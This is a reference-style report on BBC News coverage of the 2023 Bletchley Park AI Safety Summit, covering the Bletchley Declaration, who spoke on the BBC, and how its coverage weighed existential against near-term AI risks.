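# BBC News coverage of the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit, November 2023

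## The summit, the Bletchley Declaration and the surviving record of the coverage

The AI Safety Summit of 2023 was the first global summit on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The UK government hosted it on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Milton Keynes. The participants were about 150 ministers, heads of government, AI company executives, academics and campaigners. They disagreed about which dangers deserved attention. On the first day, the governments agreed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. BBC News covered the summit on television, radio, podcast and online.

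### Why Britain called it

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023. Eight days earlier, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, endorsed it. They had also met Sunak in May, when, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, they discussed how severe the extinction risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit, an idea a House of Lords committee had raised in 2018.

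The official announcement, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the experts' warning and the Downing Street meeting, but it also promoted the UK as a place for AI business. It put the British AI sector at £3.7 billion and 50,000 jobs, said that leaving the EU let the country act faster, and welcomed the American company Palantir's decision to base its European AI work in the UK. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records that Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The government had both a safety motive and a national one, and a reporter could reasonably have led with either.

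In a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak argued that the only people testing the most advanced models were the people building them, and that even they did not fully understand what they had built.

### Frontier AI, existential risk and near-term risk

The summit's official subject was frontier AI, which the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition is relative, so the models it covers change whenever somebody releases a better one. In November 2023 it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and its equivalents.

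The same document focused on two kinds of frontier risk: misuse, such as a model helping somebody carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over systems that do not share human intentions. It left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and other international bodies, but stated that this was not meant to minimise them.

That choice put the summit in the middle of an argument that had run all year. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Near-term risk is harm from AI already in use or about to be, such as wrong automated decisions, disinformation and lost jobs. An editorial in *Nature* had told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosopher's reply, argued that the editorial was too dismissive and that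 the two concerns should be addressed together. One academic in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment*, a collection of reactions to Sunak's speech, had feared a summit about "far-fetched long-term risks" and was relieved to find more on near-term risks in the papers the government released that week.

Some risks do not fit neatly into either category. A cyber attack that a current model makes slightly easier is a frontier risk by the government's definition, but it could also happen now without threatening human survival. Much of the delegates' discussion was about risks like this.

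### Who attended

The government had planned for around 100 participants. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated 31 October, lists the confirmed attendees: 27 governments besides the host, seven multilateral organisations, about forty companies and industry bodies, and a slightly larger number of universities, institutes and civil society groups. The list includes China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade unions.

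Kamala Harris, the US Vice-President, came in place of Joe Biden, and Emmanuel Macron of France did not attend. Downing Street denied that the absences were a snub, according to *We owe it to our children to grip AI risks 'early enough'* (2023), a Press Association story carried by LBC, a commercial radio station. Giorgia Meloni of Italy and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission attended, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Nick Clegg of Meta and Elon Musk.

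### The two days

Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, opened the first day, and King Charles sent a video address. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), eight roundtables took up most of the rest of the day. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

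These sessions were closed, but reporters could learn about them from participants who chose to talk. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* includes an unusually frank account from Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister. She said the companies had admitted to making products they did not fully understand, and that their safety policies sounded nice but were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework".

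The first instalment of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), published the same day, gave the official account in short summaries discussed with each chair. Participants at the table on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models pose no existential risk. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escapes human oversight, but found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. They also mentioned a possible pause in some parts of frontier development.

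The roundtable on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, used "existential" in a different sense. According to its summary, known frontier AI already poses "an existential threat to democracy", and to rights, fairness and equality. Anyone comparing coverage of the summit by searching for that word will therefore find statements from both camps.

On the second day Sunak convened a smaller group. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) described two planned sessions, one for selected governments and the United Nations, and one that added the leading companies. The main result was a plan for testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what the session agreed, lists the EU and ten governments, but not China. It also lists ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind,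 Anthropic, Meta and Musk's xAI. The governments said they would build up their own capacity to test models, and that models should be tested both before and after release.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports an agreement on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before their release. The testing statement itself is weaker. In it, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and it does not require companies to hold back a model that does badly.

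That day, countries also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body to evaluate models. Ministers met in parallel, and the second instalment of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records their concern about a near-term risk, deepfakes and disinformation in the elections due over the following year. In *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, an Associated Press report, Kinnard (2023) quoted Sunak's closing claim that the agreements would tip the balance "in favor of humanity". Sunak interviewed Musk that evening.

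### What the Declaration says

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is short and addresses present harms before frontier AI. It begins with the benefits of AI, then notes that AI systems are already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and pose significant risks there. It lists many matters that need addressing, including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection. It calls all of these "critically important" and affirms that dealing with them is urgent. It mentions manipulated and deceptive content separately.

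The Bletchley Declaration then turns to frontier AI, where it identifies substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expresses special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the power of frontier systems to amplify disinformation. Its best-known phrase states that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

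The strongest word the Bletchley Declaration uses for the potential harm from AI is "catastrophic". It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It also does not mention job losses, although it lists employment among the areas where AI is already used.

The Bletchley Declaration's commitments focus more on frontier risk than its opening paragraphs suggest. The countries welcome work in existing forums on bias, privacy and the other issues, but their own agenda covers only frontier risk. It has two parts: building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and developing corresponding policies in each country, including tools for safety testing. The countries also resolve to support an international network of research on frontier safety, continue a global dialogue and meet again in 2024.

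The declaration binds its signatories to very little. Its verbs are "resolve", "encourage", "affirm" and "recognise". "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total, once in the central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Countries may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the text creates no regulator, deadline, penalty or limit on what they may build. Its value was mainly diplomatic, because the United States, China and the EU had all signed the same description of the problem.

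Journalists on a deadline had the UK government's accompanying press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), which emphasised catastrophic harm more than the Declaration did. It quoted the sentence on catastrophic harm in full and gave bias and privacy half a sentence, as risks that countries "also noted". This is a difference in framing, which is the choice of what an account puts first, whom it quotes and which risks it calls urgent.

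### Twenty-eight or twenty-nine

Some accounts give the number of signatories as 28 and others as 29. The Declaration lists 28 countries and the European Union, so this report refers to 28 countries plus the EU.

The confusion over the count goes back to the press release. Its opening summary refers to 28 countries "including the US, EU and China", which counts the EU as one of the 28, while a later paragraph correctly refers to 28 countries "as well as the EU". The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* followed the first version and counted the EU among 28 governments. *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, a news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons, counted every name and got 29. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament on 9 November said "28 governments". A note under the Declaration probably added to the confusion by saying that "countries" can include international organisations.

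New Zealand was on the attendance list of 31 October but not on the original Declaration, while Chile was on the Declaration but not on that list. New Zealand joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024, bringing the current total to 29 countries and the EU.

### The BBC and the record of its coverage

The BBC is the UK's national public broadcaster. Its royal charter, the UK government's *BBC Charter*, guarantees its editorial independence and requires it to provide "duly accurate and impartial news". *Section five*, the impartiality rules of the broadcasting regulator Ofcom, defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. The BBC therefore need not give every view equal time, but its programmes on major questions of public policy must include an appropriately wide range of significant views.

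Everything said here about the BBC's summit output rests on second-hand accounts, meaning reports by other outlets, interviewees or institutions of what it broadcast or published. It does not rest on the BBC's own pages or recordings. Citations in reference works establish that four online articles existed:

- 28 October 2023: "Can Rishi Sunak's big summit save us from AI nightmare?", a preview of the summit.
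- 30 October: "US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety", on President Biden's executive order.
- 1 November: "AI summit brings Elon Musk and world leaders to Bletchley Park", which the BBC filed under local news for Bedfordshire, Buckinghamshire and Hertfordshire.
- 3 November: "Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will put an end to work", by Zoe Kleinman and Sean Seddon.

Only the last of these citations gives a by-line. Kleinman was the BBC's technology editor and, according to a Chatham House panel introduction, worked across BBC News, the World Service and Radio 4's *Today* programme. Another citation lists a fifth article, "UK and US sign landmark agreement on AI", dated 2 November, but its link is dead and nothing else confirms it, so it is safer to leave it out of the count.

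Most of the evidence for the broadcasts comes from the guests' organisations. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *BBC Newscast* (2023) documents a 26 October episode of the BBC's daily news podcast, in which Adam Fleming and Alex Forsyth discussed the coming summit with the professors Hannah Fry and Gina Neff. The LBC story confirms that Sunak had given the BBC an interview by 1 November, but names neither the programme nor the interviewer. BCS, the professional body for computing, records that a spokesperson talked about AI in schools on *BBC Breakfast*, Radio 5 Live and BBC Radio London, and in a BBC online article. Spokespeople for Connected by Data, a campaign group, appeared on the six and ten o'clock television news, the rolling news channel and BBC Three Counties Radio, and in a radio interview broadcast on eight regional stations.

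The surviving record favours organisations with press offices, because they document their own appearances. Nobody does the same for guests who had no institution behind them or for items that had no guest. A headline proves that an article existed and suggests its angle, but it does not show whom the article quoted or in what order. The record also contains no running orders or airtimes. There is no usable second-hand account of the BBC journalist Chris Vallance's summit reports, so none of the coverage discussed here is attributed to Vallance.

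## Who spoke on the BBC and what they said

Gina Neff's public diary is the fullest account of being a BBC guest around the summit. Neff was executive director of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge.

### 26 October: responses to Sunak's speech

After Neff attended Sunak's speech at the Royal Society, the BBC invited her to Broadcasting House, its London headquarters, to comment. Neff (2023) wrote in *AI Safety Summit Diary* that the interview ran on the Six O'Clock News, in Radio 4's evening bulletins and on the BBC News website. She argued that AI safety is more than a technical problem and that Britain would benefit from AI only if people trusted it. That trust would require training in how to use powerful tools, regulators able to deal with AI in their own sectors, and legislation on harms to people, communities and the planet. She wrote that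 none of these policies were up for discussion at the summit, although they were the ones people cared about.

Those are near-term concerns, and they were also on her centre's agenda. Its latest policy briefing had recommended tax breaks for investment in AI skills. The diary records the opinion Neff went to the BBC to express, but viewers may have heard something slightly different. A news bulletin usually has room for only a few sentences of an interview, and nobody noted which ones the BBC chose.

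That evening Neff went to the BBC's Millbank studios to record Newscast with Hannah Fry, a mathematician and broadcaster. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy lists the episode as "AI: Nothing to 'Lose Sleep Over'?" According to Neff's summary, they discussed what AI is, why people are so concerned about AI safety and what the summit was for. The summary does not cover how seriously either professor took those concerns, and there is no second-hand account of what Fry said. These gaps matter because a podcast gives guests much more time to develop an argument than a bulletin does.

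Rashik Parmar, chief executive of BCS, the professional body for computing, responded to Sunak's plans by saying, "AI won't grow up like the Terminator." He added that with "the proper steps" AI would become a trusted co-pilot from school to retirement. BCS lists the BBC, the Daily Mail and Computing among the outlets that covered its reaction, but does not specify which of Parmar's words the BBC used.

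The Terminator is a film robot that sets out to kill people, and few of those who worry about existential risk expect anything like it. The discussion paper that the government published alongside the speech raised a different concern. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a set of comments for journalists, Stuart Armstrong of the start-up Aligned AI described the paper's "bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. This would result from behaviour that nobody intended and would not require hostility. Parmar's reassurance about the Terminator does not address that argument.

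BCS was also commenting on a government that was consulting it at the time. Parmar attended a dinner that Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, hosted before the summit, and a business roundtable with another minister, Paul Scully. A government press release also quoted a BCS spokesperson praising the safety policies that leading companies had just published. These contacts do not mean that Parmar was wrong.

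The other BCS contribution, which had little to do with Sunak's plans, came from Julia Adamson, its managing director for education. She appeared in a report on AI in schools by finalists of the BBC's Young Reporters scheme.

### 1 November: the opening day

On the first morning of the summit, Neff was on Radio 4's *Woman's Hour* with the presenter Jessica Creighton and Emma Hardy of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet. They discussed abuse imagery made with AI. Neff wrote that the technology was already increasing the amount of such material because many more people now had the tools to make it. Of the documented BBC items, this one dealt most directly with a harm that was already happening.

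The guests also asked what a feminist approach to AI safety would look like. Neff drew on community workshops that a former student, Julia Slupska, had worked on. The organisers asked participants to name the cybersecurity threats they faced, make changes to protect themselves and consider the role of cybersecurity in their lives. Applied to AI, that method would start by asking the people affected what they needed protection from, whereas the summit's agenda had started from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

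Nick Clegg, a former Deputy Prime Minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, made a different case for attending to the present on *Today*, Radio 4's morning news programme. According to *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (Forrest, 2023), an article in The Independent, he called the summit a "worthwhile endeavour" but said it should not let speculative and "somewhat futuristic predictions" crowd out "proximate challenges". He also thought it made more sense to regulate the "use cases" of AI than to micromanage the technology "through the statute book".

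The first point has large commercial consequences. A law on uses might set conditions for AI that screens job applicants or produces election advertising, and would mostly bind whoever uses the AI that way, while a law on the technology would bind whoever builds the model. Meta built models and, in July 2023, had released one of them, Llama 2, for others to download and adapt. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023), an article in Fortune, reported that supporters thought the release would stop a few companies from controlling the technology, while critics feared it would help people who wanted to do harm. A company that gives a model away has little control over what others do with it, so it has more reason than most to want the law to deal with users.

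Clegg had made a similar argument on *Today* in July, when, as Hogg noted, he said that current language models were "quite stupid" and fell "far short" of the level at which they could develop autonomy. He made his best-known remark of the week, which compared fears of AI to the "moral panic" over video games in the 1980s, at an event in London, not in the BBC interview. Forrest's article reports it a few paragraphs above the *Today* quotations, so a reader could easily assume they all came from the interview.

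Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, told the BBC that Clegg was "absolutely right to highlight" the risks to elections, and that the summit would discuss them that day. He said there was "a range of different buckets of risks", the first of which was societal and included bias, disinformation and deepfakes. Forrest does not name the programme on which Dowden spoke.

Dowden may have meant "first" as most important, or just as first on his list. Either way it was an odd order for a minister, because the government's introduction to the summit had concentrated on misuse and loss of control and had left bias and misinformation largely to other forums. He may simply have begun with the risk he had been discussing. Donelan gave a different order the next day, when she told Times Radio that losing control of AI was the biggest concern. LBC's *'Terminator-style' loss of control is biggest AI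 risk, Technology Secretary says* (2023) reported that she called a Terminator-style outcome a "potential area" where development could lead, but added that "there are several stages before that".

The one long extract available from Sunak's own BBC interview that Wednesday is about Elon Musk, whom Sunak was due to interview the following evening. PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* reproduced Sunak's defence of having Musk at the summit. Sunak said it was "great" that Musk had joined. He said Musk had invested in and developed AI himself, and had talked for over a decade about its potential risks and the need for countries and companies to manage them together. Sunak added that all the major AI companies had sent representatives, which he called crucial, and that many of their chief executives were asking for government to be involved.

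The extract mentions "potential risks" without identifying any, so it does not show which risk Sunak put first. In it, he justified the presence of industry by citing Musk's record as an investor and developer. Critics thought that record counted against Musk. Tania Duarte, co-founder of the non-profit We and AI, told PoliticsHome that the self-driving technology at Musk's car company, Tesla, was late and unsafe. In the same article, Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, said that a government serious about policymaking would have invited different people. The article also reported a Savanta poll in which 55 per cent of the British public said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. It is unclear whether the BBC put any of these objections to Sunak.

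### The mix of speakers

The list of individuals so far consists of two serving ministers, one technology executive, two academics, two people from BCS and one from a child-protection charity. Spokespeople for the campaign group Connected by Data also belong on it. Andrew Roughan, chief executive of the innovation company Plexal, probably should not be included, because his BBC News interview with the presenter Ben Thompson took place during London Tech Week in June. Plexal publicised the interview as the summit opened.

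These speakers are a fairly broad group, and industry does not dominate it, but the record is too patchy to calculate percentages. Sam Altman of OpenAI and many other executives were at Bletchley Park, and any of them may have spoken to a BBC reporter without another outlet reporting it. The record is also uneven in detail, because newspapers quoted Clegg, Dowden and Sunak word for word, as political news usually does, while the account of Neff's views is her own paraphrase.

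Neff, Clegg and Dowden all directed attention towards more immediate harms, but they differed on policy. Neff wanted legislation and stronger regulators, while Clegg favoured leaving the technology itself unregulated. In a short clip, an executive who calls extinction speculative may sound like a researcher who wants more attention to jobs and communities. A programme that chose guests only by the risks they stressed could therefore present people with opposite policies as one side of the debate.

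Knowing the speakers' interests is not enough to tell who was right. Hogg reported a disagreement between Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Ng suggested that large companies might find talk of danger convenient, because strict rules would protect them from competition with openly available models. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. By Ng's account, the companies that warned of danger had a motive to do so, just as Meta had a motive to play it down. Ideally, an interviewer would ask both sides about their motives.

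### Guests who thought extinction a serious risk

Nobody on the list is on record as telling the BBC that week that AI might cause human extinction, but the BBC may still have had a guest who said so. Most of the list comes from the records of organisations that mainly worked on near-term questions, and it lacks Fry's views and most of Sunak's interview. It is also unknown whom the BBC quoted on the "AI nightmare" in the headline of its online preview of the summit.

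BBC journalists could easily have found such a voice. On the day of Sunak's speech, for example, the Science Media Centre offered reporters a comment from Armstrong. He had built a company around the danger of AI pursuing unintended goals, and he said it had made substantial progress. The company also stood to gain if others shared his worry. There is no record of whether any BBC programme used the comment.

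Two years earlier, the BBC had given this side of the argument one of its most prestigious platforms. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, delivered the 2021 Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series by a leading thinker. He was the first computer scientist chosen for them and gave four lectures on AI. In the first, he asked whether fears of AI are well founded, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021). Russell later signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The lectures show that the BBC had no policy of keeping such people off the air, but they don't show who appeared during the week of the summit.

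Prominent scientists had been warning about existential risk in the British press for a decade. A history of the subject on a University of Nottingham blog dates the first media coverage to 2012, when Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and two colleagues set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Rees and the centre dominated newspaper discussion for some time afterwards. Parmar's joke was an old one, as some tabloids had called it the centre for Terminator studies.

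### Whom British media had quoted before

Researchers have counted sources in British AI coverage, though not in coverage of the summit. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, used mixed methods to analyse eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets, including the BBC. The others were the Telegraph, the Mail, the Guardian, HuffPost and the UK edition of Wired, according to *Making Robots Public* (2019), a Wolfson College, Cambridge, notice for a talk on the research. The researchers chose the six to cover a range of political leanings.

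The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) reports that nearly 60 per cent of articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry also supplied 33 per cent of sources, mostly chief executives and other senior figures. This was six times the number from government and nearly twice the number from universities, which implies shares of roughly 5 or 6 per cent and 17 or 18 per cent respectively. The press release describes the 33 per cent as a share of articles, but a share of sources fits better with the comparison and with the factsheet's abstract, which refers to a plurality of sources. Twelve per cent of articles mentioned Musk.

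The study also found that right-leaning outlets gave more prominence to economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones to discrimination, bias and privacy. J. Scott Brennen, the lead author, noted that news organisations had been cutting specialist science and technology reporting. Journalists and commentators rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve.

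These numbers are a baseline for 2023, but the BBC's summit coverage may have differed. They pool six outlets, so the BBC's own share of industry sources could have been well above or below a third. They also describe ordinary months, when product launches were the usual reason to write about AI. The summit was a government event with ministers available to talk, so officials probably supplied a larger share of sources than the earlier figure of roughly one in eighteen.

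The dependence on industry seems to have lasted. In the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a later review of the research, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen concluded that industry sources still tend to lead coverage of AI. He also complained of sensationalist stories about killer robots and "wild claims about possible future existential risks", so his review criticises journalists for both excessive enthusiasm and excessive alarm. The more recent *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared the risks reported by news outlets in different countries and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most emphasis. It measured the topics of articles but did not count the people quoted in them.

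## How the BBC weighed existential and near-term risk

Two quotations in The Week partly show how one BBC article ranked the risks. They appear in *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*, a round-up of press opinion published just before the summit, which gave neither the article's title nor its date. The article was probably the BBC's preview of 28 October, "Can Rishi Sunak's big summit save us from AI nightmare?", because the only other BBC article known from those days was about President Biden's executive order.

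The Week reported that, according to the BBC, some experts feared the summit had "got its priorities wrong". It also quoted the BBC itself as writing that the "risk of extreme doomsday scenarios are comparatively small" and that many people would be more worried by "more immediate threats, far closer to home".

The Week presents the claim that the risk is small as the BBC's own view. If it was, the BBC took a side on a question that divided the field. But the quotation starts partway through a sentence, so the original may have had "they say" or "critics argue" in front of it, in which case the BBC was only reporting experts' criticism.

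The claim is about probability, but priorities also depend on how bad the outcome would be. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction. That is much lower than the chance that some people will lose their jobs to AI, but it is high for an outcome so severe.

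The Week then listed energy use and jobs among the most pressing of the closer threats. It used its own words and gave no attribution, so it is unclear whether the examples came from the BBC article. It was fair to criticise the summit over jobs, because the government had left mass automation to other forums. The round-up took only a point or two from each outlet, such as Sunak's political motives from The Times and strained relations with allies from Politico. The BBC article could therefore have set out the case for worrying about extinction at length, and The Week could have left it out.

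### Zoe Kleinman at Chatham House

Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, explained at much greater length how she ranked the risks when she spoke on a panel at Chatham House, the international affairs think tank, a week before the summit. Her remarks were on the record, and Chatham House later published a transcript. The remarks show what one senior journalist thought, but they don't establish what she or her colleagues put on air.

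Christopher Townsend, an audience member, said that governments regulate banks so that they don't fail and aircraft so that they don't fall out of the sky, and asked what the equivalent big risk was with AI. Kleinman replied that the discussion tends to get "quite dystopian and sci-fi quite quickly", with powerful people, "generally men", warning of killer robots and existential threat. She agreed that this was "part of the story", but said there were many more immediate and "mundane harms" to worry about first.

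Kleinman began with automated decisions, asking where people can go to challenge an AI tool's decision about them if they think it is wrong. That same day, somebody had told her that their 14-year-old son was in trouble because his school thought ChatGPT had written his essay. The boy insisted that he had written it himself, but he had to disprove the accusation, and Kleinman could not see how he would. Safety tests on frontier models, the main result of the summit's second day, would not have helped him do so.

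Kleinman found the effect on office work "even more worrying". The week before, she had seen a demonstration of Microsoft's Copilot, which puts the technology behind ChatGPT into Office programs. It drafted replies to email chains she had not read and summarised meetings she had not attended. It also made a PowerPoint presentation in 43 seconds from a document it had drafted about a fictional product. She called it "an absolute game changer".

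Kleinman said that when the BBC ran its story about Copilot, people wrote in to say how much money the tool would save them, and one woman thought it would save her business. Kleinman asked what would happen to the people whose job was to make presentations. She expected new occupations to appear, as search engine optimisation had with the internet, but predicted "a very bumpy ride" for many people in the short term. Soon afterwards she co-wrote the BBC's article on Musk's prediction that AI would end work.

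Her case for putting mundane harms first was concrete, but she argued against "killer robots", an easy target, as Rashik Parmar of BCS had done with the Terminator. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who would later lead the "State of the Science" report, had already described loss of control to the same audience without mentioning robots. He said that nobody knows how to build an AI system that will behave as intended, and that companies are competing to build stronger ones quickly.

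Kleinman was also more positive about the summit than the experts in the BBC preview. She said that Sunak was "obsessed with AI" and was right to be, and that Britain had enough talent to be "at the table" even without the money and infrastructure of the large American companies. She did not consider it controversial to invite China. She thought it would be "mad" to leave out such a big player, and was more afraid that China would stay away and leave "a cosy room full of US Big Tech mates". In principle she would have invited Russia and North Korea too, though she knew that would not happen.

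Meg Davis, a professor at the University of Warwick, asked about the private sector's role in the debate and mentioned criticism of the summit's "frontier AI" framing. Kleinman answered that "a hell of a lot of lobbying" was going on, because companies want to shape the rules that will affect them. Rules also give a company some protection, since it can say it followed them. She still thought the companies had to be involved, because they know what they are building and how quickly it will change.

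She did not address the point about the term "frontier AI". That point matters for news coverage because a journalist who reports on frontier AI in the summit's sense leaves out the older, simpler systems that make many of the decisions she was worried about.

### The other panellists

Only Bengio responded directly to Kleinman's list. He said the things she had described were very important and people would feel them in their lives, but he thought the big short-term risks were to national security, from terrorists and other bad actors using AI. Earlier he had said that cyberattacks would become more dangerous as AI got better at programming, and that current systems already made it very easy to design toxic chemicals. He and Kleinman were both talking about the next few years, so they differed more over the scale of the harm than its timing.

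Bengio's main remedy was to track computing power. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. He said only three companies could make those chips, and fewer than a handful could train the models. A government could therefore require developers to register their largest systems, and could stop a purchase of, say, 20,000 chips until it had investigated. He admitted that this dealt with frontier risks, which were "only part of the picture". He also said that the media had talked about safety a great deal over the previous six months, but that decision-makers still lacked a scientific assessment like the ones they get on climate change.

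Before Kleinman spoke about harms, Francine Bennett had called the summit's focus "a bit too narrow". Bennett was interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. She said that algorithms were already part of everyday life, that British regulators probably could not yet oversee them properly, and that the government knew how to fix that. But she thought she and Bengio wanted many of the same outcomes. When Townsend asked about the big risk, she questioned whether there was just one. She said the rules for cars cover emissions, seat belts and parking as well as crashes, and she expected the rules for AI to be just as varied.

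Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, had also spoken before Kleinman's answer. She said the debate about risks can get polarised, "but it's not either/or". She described the two institutes' joint survey of about 4,000 people in Britain on what would help them trust AI. Respondents most wanted laws and regulations that made AI safe, followed by the right to appeal to a person against an algorithm's decision, which the 14-year-old in Kleinman's example lacked.

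Katie O'Donovan, Google's director of public policy in the UK, saw arguments on both sides about the summit's scope. Asked whether AI could kill democracy, she advised against thinking "only in existential terms" and pointed to Britain's election law and experienced regulators. Nick Clegg took a similar position on *Today* the following week. Innes objected that personalised messages tested on vast numbers of citizens were not the same as leaflets through doors.

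### Does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

If the summit had its priorities wrong, the likely harm was that people paid less attention to something else. Critics of existential warnings often make this argument, and the 2023 *Nature* editorial made it bluntly. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later took a milder position. It said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

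*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into causal steps and questions each one. In one version, the talk increases hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract money, that would not necessarily make anybody neglect bias or disinformation. These objections show that the argument needs evidence, but its conclusion could still be true.

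Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about near-term risk. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about existential risk, along with their opening text. Other groups read about near-term risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content.

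Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines. The adjusted P-value corrects for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect (points) | Adjusted P |
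|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause near-term harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of near-term harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
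| Impact of near-term harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about near-term risk, and in Study 1 they raised it slightly.

The exception is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of near-term harm in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. But only Study 2 had British participants, and the main article does not report their results separately. The evidence that talk of existential risk does not distract people from near-term harm is therefore weaker for the BBC's home audience than for Americans.

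The experiments give some support to the BBC preview's claim about what worries people. In Study 3, participants rated near-term harms as more likely than existential ones but about equal in impact. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that public concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They work for advocacy and communications groups, so they were looking for messages that would move people.

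None of this shows what happens to a news agenda. A participant can give both risks ten out of ten, but a bulletin has a fixed length, so an item about extinction takes time from something else. Reading five headlines once also differs from following months of coverage, and the participants were neither editors nor ministers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

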